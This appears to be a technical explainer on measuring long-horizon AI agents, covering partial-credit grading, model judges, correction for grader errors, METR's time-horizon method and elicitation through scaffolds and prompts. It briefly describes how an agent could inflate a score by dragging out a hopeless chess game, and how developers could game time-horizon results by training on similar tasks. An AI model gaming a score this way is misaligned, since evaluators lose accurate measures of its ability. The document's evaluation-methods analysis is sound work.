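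R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose an agent must reproduce a figure from a scientific paper. It installs the software (1), runs the experiment (1), matches 60% of the measurements (0.6) and fails to produce the figure (0). With equal weights, it scores 2.6/4, or 0.65. If the figure counts three times as much as each of the other parts, the same work scores 2.6/6, or 0.43. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench uses equal weights by default, but designers can raise the weight of the final goal. In tasks that involve repairing a faulty program, most of the credit comes from hidden test cases with complications such as missing values or rotated images.

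Li and colleagues count a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. In the first version, published in July 2026, 50 of 782 runs reached that mark, 241 scored below 0.05, and 491 fell in between. Ten of the 17 models never got a perfect score, so a strict pass-or-fail grade would have left them tied. Partial credit separates them, although not always reliably. Four models that solved one task each had average scores between 0.27 and 0.32, and with one run per task, a gap that small could be chance.

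Partial scores also show where runs end. Ninety runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and in 14 the agent stopped on its own at 0.75 or above, apparently believing it had finished. Seven different models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 on the same legal task, with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to agents checking their work poorly. But when seven models stop at nearly the same point, a designer should also check whether the grader requires something missing from the instructions.

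For the second version, published in October, Li and colleagues graded each run every 30 minutes. They found that 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin earlier work. Of 1,145 runs by 15 models, 192 passed. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks with an average score of 0.69, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 with an average of 0.67.

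The scaffold also graded the work whenever an agent claimed to have finished, and let the agent continue if the claim was wrong. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed to have finished 24 times on average. The agent learns from each rejection that something is still wrong, so the scores may be somewhat higher than if it could submit only once.

On the 30 tasks in which agents reconstruct a scientific program, the average score was 0.221 under pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Li and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail grading discards a lot of progress. That is only true if the agent has to understand the program to earn partial credit. If it can earn partial credit by producing a program that runs and prints output in the right format, much of the gap is credit for routine work.

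Partial credit is most informative when few agents finish the whole task and each part is useful by itself or necessary for the whole. It can mislead when an agent can raise its score without getting closer to the goal. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent plays chess against a program stronger than any human and is scored on how long it lasts. This scoring shows differences between agents that will all lose, but an agent can score well by dragging out a hopeless game.

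The score also depends on how well the program worked before the repair. The second programmer in the bicycle-hire trial got 5,969 of 6,000 invoices right, or 99.5%. If the unrepaired program already gets 90% right, an agent that does nothing scores 0.90. The designer can subtract this baseline and rescale, so that doing nothing scores 0 and the programmer scores 0.95. That is still a high score for a program that overcharges students. Pass rate and average score ranked the 17 models somewhat differently (a rank correlation of 0.74), so evaluators should report both.

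### Rubrics, model judges and experts

No automatic test can determine whether a lesson explains an idea well. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) graded such work with rubrics, which are written criteria with a scale. In 33 tasks, agents turned designs from Figma, a design program, into working web pages. Agents also produced 183 chapters of teaching material, such as videos and presentations, from a set of sources.

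For the web pages, three models from different developers read the transcripts and rated how the agents worked on a scale from 1 to 5, using criteria written by four experienced engineers. The criteria refer to events that a judge can find in the transcript, such as the agent saving the design's shared colours and fonts in a file before building the page's components. Checking for such an event is easier than deciding whether the agent "planned well".

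Gupta and Chandwani measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On the same 92 runs, the average kappa between the models was 0.60 with the engineers' criteria and 0.46 with criteria that a model had written. Gupta and Chandwani attribute the higher agreement to the engineers' expertise, but the engineers wrote four criteria and the model wrote eight, so the shorter list may explain part of the difference.

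The model judges agreed with each other far more than with a human expert. On individual runs, kappa between the expert and the model judges was 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the working methods, barely better than chance. The second figure is less surprising because the expert saw only the pages. Both the expert and the judges ranked the Gemini CLI agent below Claude Code and Codex, so model judges may be good enough for a rough ranking over many runs. On this evidence, their judgment of a single run has little value, though some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, since there was only one expert.

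For the teaching material, human experts preferred Codex and Gemini CLI equally often, in 34.2% of their comparisons. A model judge preferred Gemini CLI in 47.8% and Codex in 33.1%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy. Model judges can also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge evaluating agents that handle customer transactions found about a fifth of the defects, and in one set of conversations it flagged none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

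Experts can notice faults that neither tests nor rubrics cover. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), for example, maintainers rejected code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. OpenAI uses trained reviewers to grade GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, and considers the expense increasingly necessary. At an hour per run, one expert would need about 20 working weeks to grade the 782 runs of the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. It is usually more practical to have experts grade a sample and use their grades to measure the errors of a cheaper grader.

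### How grader errors distort a comparison

Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong solutions and fails 15% of correct ones. It grades 1,000 runs from each of two models, and the stronger model actually succeeds three times as often as the weaker one.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 300 | 100 |
| Correct solutions that pass | 255 | 85 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 70 | 90 |
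| Measured success rate | 32.5% | 17.5% |

The threefold lead now looks less than twofold, and more than half of the weaker model's passes are false. In general:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false-failure rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

False passes inflate scores the most when the true success rate is low, because there are more wrong solutions for the grader to accept. If a grader passes 10% of wrong solutions and fails 15% of correct ones, a model that never succeeds scores 10% and a perfect model scores 85%. Scores are too high for models with a true success rate below 40% and too low for models above it.

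An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges:

true rate = (measured rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate)

For the weaker model, this gives (0.175 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 10%.

### Estimating the error rates by hand

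To estimate the error rates, the evaluator has experts grade a random sample of passed runs and another of failed runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which may have influenced the people checking it.

Suppose experts check 130 of the stronger model's 325 passes and find 28 wrong. They also check 135 of its 675 failures and find 9 correct. The evaluator first scales these counts up to all 1,000 runs:

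| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 255 | 70 | 325 |
| Failed | 45 | 630 | 675 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong solutions that passed, 70/700 or 10%. The false-failure rate is the share of correct solutions that failed, 45/300 or 15%. The experts' counts have to be scaled up because they checked two in five passes but only one in five failures. Without scaling, the false-pass rate would come out as 28/154, or 18%, and the false-failure rate as 9/111, or 8%. The formula would then estimate the model's true success rate as 19% instead of 30%.

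Small samples can make the correction useless. If experts find that 10 of 100 randomly chosen wrong solutions passed, the 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Across that range, the weaker model's corrected success rate varies from almost 0% to 15%, even if the false-failure rate is known exactly. In the study of recommenders, one error rate was estimated from only three examples, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the two error rates sum to nearly 100%, because the grader then barely distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones.

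The table already gives the stronger model's true success rate, 300 in 1,000, so the formula is mainly useful for models whose runs nobody has checked by hand. Applying it to those models assumes that the grader has the same error rates on every model's work. That assumption can fail, for instance if one model writes unusual but correct code that narrow tests reject. The evaluator should have experts check some runs from each model and, if the error rates clearly differ, estimate them separately for each model.

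## Timing people and computing a time horizon

A pass rate depends on the mix of tasks. A model that passes 60% of one collection may pass only 30% of another with longer tasks, and neither figure is a good measure of what the model can do. METR therefore converts passes and failures into a task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this was generally true of METR's own tasks, where human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

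### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. Kwa and colleagues paid them extra for speed or success. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that people attempting the RE-Bench research tasks could also use language models. That help probably shortened their times, which would lower the horizons of the models METR tests.

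The people being timed know their field but have never seen the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and thinks they probably take longer than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data, report that about four people typically attempt each task. METR combines the times from successful attempts using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If one person needs 4 hours and another needs 16, the geometric mean is 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 10. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, estimates in his METR note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that ordinary averages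 would make the times about 25% longer.

METR leaves out the times of people who fail, so in the bicycle-hire trial it would ignore the second programmer's 8 hours 20 minutes. Leaving these times out tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. Kwa agrees that counting a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would lengthen the estimates. He defends leaving failures out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted the failed attempts, and the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. How much of that increase is justified depends on why people failed, so an evaluator should ask each person for the reason when they stop.

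Some tasks have no usable human times, because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. For these, METR uses either a researcher's estimate, for which the researcher may consult an expert, or the time someone took in a quality trial. METR uses these substitutes for 29% of all tasks, but for a much larger share of the long ones. In the January 2026 collection, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Having four people attempt each of the other 26 would take at least 832 hours of skilled work.

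In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, another note for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) estimated how inaccurate the times are by comparing people who had completed the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error; by Barry's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

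### The formula

METR runs each agent on each task several times, usually six to eight, and records each run as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's human time:

P(success) = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses log₂, so each doubling of task length has the same effect, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the logistic function gives 0.5. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

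The same curve also gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts success four times in five. The logistic function equals 0.8 when x = ln 4, or about 1.386, so:

log₂ h₈₀ = log₂ h₅₀ − 1.386 / β

METR first reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings. β is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. With these values, the formula gives a chance of success for any task length:

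| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot. Near the middle of this curve, each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points. If Opus 4.5 succeeded on 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would double.

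### Higher rates of success

The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% horizon, though a buyer who needs reliable work might prefer it. METR fits each model's success curve with only two parameters, so results on hard tasks affect the whole curve. Kwa notes that when a model improves on tasks it usually fails, its 80% horizon can fall, because the extra successes flatten the curve and it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

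Barry also found that the formula predicted results on unseen task families better when every model had the same slope. If the slopes really are the same, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about the model.

Analysts disagree on whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) argues that they are about ten times too long, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. A statistician who works with METR replied to Moss, agreeing that the calculation should average over that variation. But his own version, using similar data, gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and therefore about 20 times as long as Moss's.

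A 99% horizon can't be measured reliably yet. Kwa estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If a faulty grader made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### What a horizon does not mean

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, because they take fewer actions and write code more quickly. How long they run also depends on the budget, and too small a budget can shorten the measured horizon.

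An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every five-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the fitted curve were right and the runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%. Repeating a failed task is therefore less useful than the horizon might suggest, and an evaluator usually learns more from adding a new task than from running an old one again.

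A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. Nathan Witkin observes in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026) that people often share METR's results to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that, partly because most jobs are less clearly specified than its tasks, involve other people and depend on background knowledge. According to Kwa, some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways that take a person longer to sort out.

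Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. The method may not work at all for some collections of tasks. The price of a freelance job in SWE-Lancer should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. Kwa says he doesn't know why. Before computing a horizon for a new collection, an evaluator should plot success against human time and check that success falls as the time increases.

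### Does the curve fit?

Until March 2026, METR's own calculation contained a mistake. Its curve-fitting program penalised steep slopes, a common technique called regularisation, and this made every curve too flat. Strong models pass most tasks in the collection, so a flatter curve through their results drops to 50% at a longer task length, giving them longer horizons. The mistake tended to shorten weak models' horizons. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

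Barry then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the upper limit of the collection and so depended most on the method.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Count all runs on tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
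| Adjust for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The 9-hour result is the strangest, because Barry removed the model's failures on very short tasks and its horizon fell. METR's formula treats success on those tasks as almost certain, so even a few failures are strong evidence against a steep curve. The fitting program flattens the curve to make the failures less improbable, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve could be steeper, so the 50% horizon fell and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

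*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". The curve summarises results but doesn't explain why a model fails on longer problems. Since no theory requires this shape, the evaluator has to check that it fits.

Nguyen and Fithian made the most thorough check, in October 2026, using 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data:

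P(success) = logistic(a − β × f(log₂ t))

Here a is the model's ability, and the function f converts human time into difficulty for a model. The same f applies to every model, and its only constraint is that difficulty never decreases as human time increases.

In another version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so that one half-hour task could be harder than another. This approach comes from item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates. The two are estimated together because each depends on the other.

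Researchers found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons increased tenfold.

To test their versions, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both versions did better than a shared-slope form of METR's formula on all 12 measures, but for most individual models the differences were too small to be sure of. The gains came mainly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for those models were outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

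The reanalysis therefore changes the interpretation of old results more than that of current ones. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's figures are thus good measures of relative ability, even where converting them into minutes is misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks now available, so anyone adding multi-day tasks would have to recheck its shape.

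Kwa himself had recommended a spline for anyone with enough tasks. METR kept the simpler curve because it was easier to understand and because METR had too few tasks to fit many more parameters. Barry fitted a separate spline to each model, but these did no better than the simpler curve. Nguyen and Fithian addressed the shortage of data by fitting a single spline shared across all the models.

### Errors in the human times

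METR's formula treats the human time for each task as exact. In a check published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because independent errors on many tasks partly cancel out.

Errors that all tasks share don't cancel out. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as the professionals they represent, every task would look twice as long, and every model's horizon would double. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. But such an error would affect old and new models alike, so it would hardly change the estimated rate of progress, which moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

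Errors that grow with task length are more worrying. For example, if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

Random errors can also make the longest tasks look too long. A task may rank among the longest because it takes 20 hours, or because it takes 10 and someone overestimated it. This tends to lengthen the horizons of the strongest models. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extending the trend backwards to zero error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The correction is very uncertain. When he added about as much error as he thought the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.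 As a simpler test, he treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

Kwa replies that random errors in the human times had little effect on the overall trend, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Even an error that grew with task length would not change the trend much over that range. But he accepts his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

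*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's success rates instead of a fixed 50%, because people also fail more often on long tasks. The horizon is then the longest task on which the model is at least as reliable as a person. However, METR's human participants sometimes gave up, and stronger incentives might have kept them going. The horizon is also unstable, because the success curves for models and people both slope gently and can cross at a task length far beyond any that anyone has tried. A follow-up is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years.

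### The 16-hour limit

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results. The 95% confidence interval for that model's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for the time horizon by bootstrapping. It samples at random from its task families, tasks and runs, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then computes the horizon again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval is wide when the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are drawn.

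For a very capable model, the time horizon estimate depends on only a few tasks. The collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds on half of those 31, its success rate on another 31 tasks of the same kind could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower by chance alone. With a slope like that of Opus 4.5, a difference of that size would multiply or divide the horizon by about 3.5. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range somewhat. The interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of about 2.5 on either side of its midpoint.

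The upper end of the interval is the least certain. Results on many shorter tasks show that the model can do at least several hours' work, but only its failures on very long tasks can show where its ability ends. If a random draw leaves out several of those failures, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until well past 30 hours, where there are no tasks to check it against. The upper limit of 55 hours comes from extending the curve this way. The interval also doesn't account for error in the human times, most of which are estimates for tasks this long.

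Opus 4.6 had the same problem in March. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is a bit less than half the estimate, and the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. All five results in Barry's table are well within the interval.

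That table also shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. When Barry left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, while those of most other models changed by only 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Barry thinks these successes are probably genuine and not the result of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is also especially good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

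In December 2025 *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that the original collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' horizons were then moving through. The task topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. A METR author, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable margins of error. That was reasonable when the aim was to estimate a trend over several years, but it leaves too few tasks to measure one very capable model precisely.

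Adding more long tasks narrows the interval around a model's estimated time horizon. On METR's original collection, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. Models then improved faster than METR could add tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

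Two models can be compared even if their intervals overlap. Both attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy collection raises both horizons, and Kwa says the difference between the models is somewhat less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest. He still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. When a horizon is close to the limit of the collection, the evaluator can report the lower end of the interval (8.5 hours for Mythos Preview) and list the long tasks that each model passed and failed.

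## Choosing the scaffold, tools and prompts

A time horizon, like any other score, describes a model in a particular scaffold. A different scaffold can change the score greatly, so relying on one test can mean badly underestimating the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in its first test on them. When a later project put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

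Elicitation is the search for changes to the scaffold, tools and prompts that improve a model's performance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold by three things it controls: what the model sees, how its actions are carried out, and when the run ends. Any of these can hide an ability the model has, for example if the model never sees the relevant part of a file, the scaffold cuts off a slow command, or the run ends before the model has checked its work.

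### Reading the failures of a plain agent

Elicitation usually starts with a plain agent that has short instructions and a command line. The evaluator runs it, reads the transcripts of its failures and decides which ones reflect a lack of ability. Guidelines from METR (2024) sort failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
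| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on development tasks, but leave it alone in the final test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Decide during development which of the other two treatments to use |

A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if the agent keeps erring in the same direction. An agent that always assumes a task is easier than it is may only need another sentence in its instructions. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, its judgement is poor. METR offered these categories as informed guesses, before it had used them in a full evaluation.

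The same symptom can have different causes. For example, an agent may fail to follow an instruction because the scaffold deleted it, which is a spurious failure, or because the agent's own summary of earlier work was too short, which is a trade-off. If the instruction was still in its context and the agent ignored it, the failure is real. The evaluator has to read the transcript to find out which happened.

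Suppose an evaluator runs a plain agent four times on each of ten software repairs like the bicycle-hire task, and 12 of the 40 runs pass. In nine of the failures, the file-viewing tool showed only the first 500 lines, so the agent never saw the faulty code. In seven, the agent submitted without comparing its invoices with the checked ones. In the other 12 failures, it made the comparison but misunderstood the fault.

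The evaluator repairs the viewing tool and changes nothing else. The agent now passes 17 runs, and none of the failures involve unseen code. The rise from 12 to 17 could be luck, but a problem that had occurred nine times probably didn't disappear by chance, so counting each type of failure is often more informative than the score. Next, the evaluator adds an instruction to compare the invoices before submitting, and passes rise to 22. The evaluator then adds a planning step, but removes it because the agent passes only 21 runs and costs more to run. If the evaluator had made all three changes at once, the score would have risen from 12 to 21 and the planning step would have seemed to help.

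When a spurious failure appears in the final test, METR lets the evaluator fix it and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is the riskiest option, because an agent that stopped early might have failed anyway. Rerunning failures can also inflate a score. If an agent passes 50 of 100 runs and the evaluator wrongly treats ten real failures as spurious, about five of the ten will pass on the rerun, raising the score to about 55%. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that misclassified failures can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is.

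### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and that they transferred poorly between models and tasks. In July 2025 it described a checklist for its own researchers. The main steps in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* can be put in this order:

1. Establish a baseline, so that there is something to compare each change with.
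2. Choose the type of analysis.
3. Run a pilot study, which can expose broken tools before the expensive runs begin.
4. Check how the development tasks differ from the test tasks, and make sure no information leaks from one to the other.
5. Find and fix egregious failures, and confirm that the agent uses its tools properly.
6. Try every prompting technique that could help, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
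7. Report what failed as well as what worked, in a shared format, so that colleagues don't repeat the experiment.

The Institute treats the more intuitive parts of prompt and scaffold design as a craft whose norms are still changing. Methods transfer poorly between models, so a fix that helped last year's model needs to be tested again on this year's. For example, an instruction to plan first may only waste tokens if the new model already does so.

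The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also considers it best practice to preregister an evaluation, which means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before receiving the model. Evaluators can set in advance the number of development rounds, the rule for stopping and the analysis of the final test, even though they can't yet know how a new model will fail.

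### Keeping development and test tasks apart

An evaluator who tunes a scaffold on the test tasks will report too high a score, even if none of the changes help. Suppose an agent has an even chance on each of 50 tasks, and the evaluator tries ten equally good versions of the instructions. Each version's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 61% on the test tasks but 50% on new ones.

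Luck has less effect if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, as METR's agents often do. But an evaluator can still overfit the instructions to the test. For example, after reading a failed run on the bicycle-hire task, they might add "check the order in which discounts and limits apply". That instruction gives away part of the answer to this task but barely helps the agent repair other programs.

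The International Network calls tuning on the test data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends setting aside two to five tasks for free experimentation, 70–80% of the collection for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share of the collection. With 100 long tasks, about 25 would be left for the final score. If a model passed half of them, its score would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The Network's guidance formally covers simpler automated tests, not agents.

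METR does the opposite in its time-horizon measurements. It uses a small development set to choose a scaffold, such as Claude Code, Codex or ReAct (a simple loop in which the model reasons and then acts), and to fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent on the larger test set. This division is probably better for long tasks, because an evaluator can learn from hundreds of steps in a single failed run, whereas a precise final score requires many different tasks. However, a small development set may not include some problems that appear in the test set.

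Evaluators can also have an AI model do the tuning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a builder model designs a scaffold for a weaker model using a random 2% of the test cases. Each trial has a cost, and the builder must record every change and can run the scaffold on the full hidden test set only once. These rules are good for human evaluators too.

### What each kind of change does

Instructions are the easiest part of the setup to change. METR's guidelines suggest including general facts the model may lack, such as the date, how the tools work and how much of the token budget remains. Exact wording seems to matter little for a modern model that only has to answer a question. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructions can have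 a larger effect on an agent because they also influence when it checks its work and when it stops.

Better tools can help an agent use fewer tokens without making it much more successful. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The mini-swe-agent scaffold provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Pi and OpenCode also gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. This mismatch crashed the grader in 13 runs after an agent had rebuilt part of the software with its own version.

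Adding features to a scaffold doesn't reliably improve a model's performance. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that GPT-4o solves 23.2% of coding tasks in SWE-agent, which lets the model decide each step, and 38.8% in Agentless, which has a deliberately narrow design. It concludes that well-chosen basic tools matter more than the number of features.

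Context management determines what the model can still see after hours of work. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to delete or summarise old material. A short summary may leave out something important, while a long one fills up the space again. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared three ways to keep an agent working for 12 hours. The basic scaffold kept one session going and prevented the agent from ending it early. The second set-up added planning and self-checking by also having the agent write down a goal at the start and mark it complete only after validating the work. The third, called a Ralph loop, repeatedly started a new session in the same folder. Each new session read a file of progress notes from earlier sessions instead of the whole transcript. The second and third set-ups often beat the basic one, but not for every model and task.

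Evaluators can also use several agents, which may divide the work, criticise each other or produce rival solutions for another agent to choose from. Using several agents takes more computation, so a fair comparison should give the team and the single agent the same total budget. *MedicalHarness* counts every helper call, such as a request to summarise earlier work, towards the run's budget. There is little evidence that dividing the work helps by itself. In TasteVal, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same alone as when it shared the work with a copy of itself.

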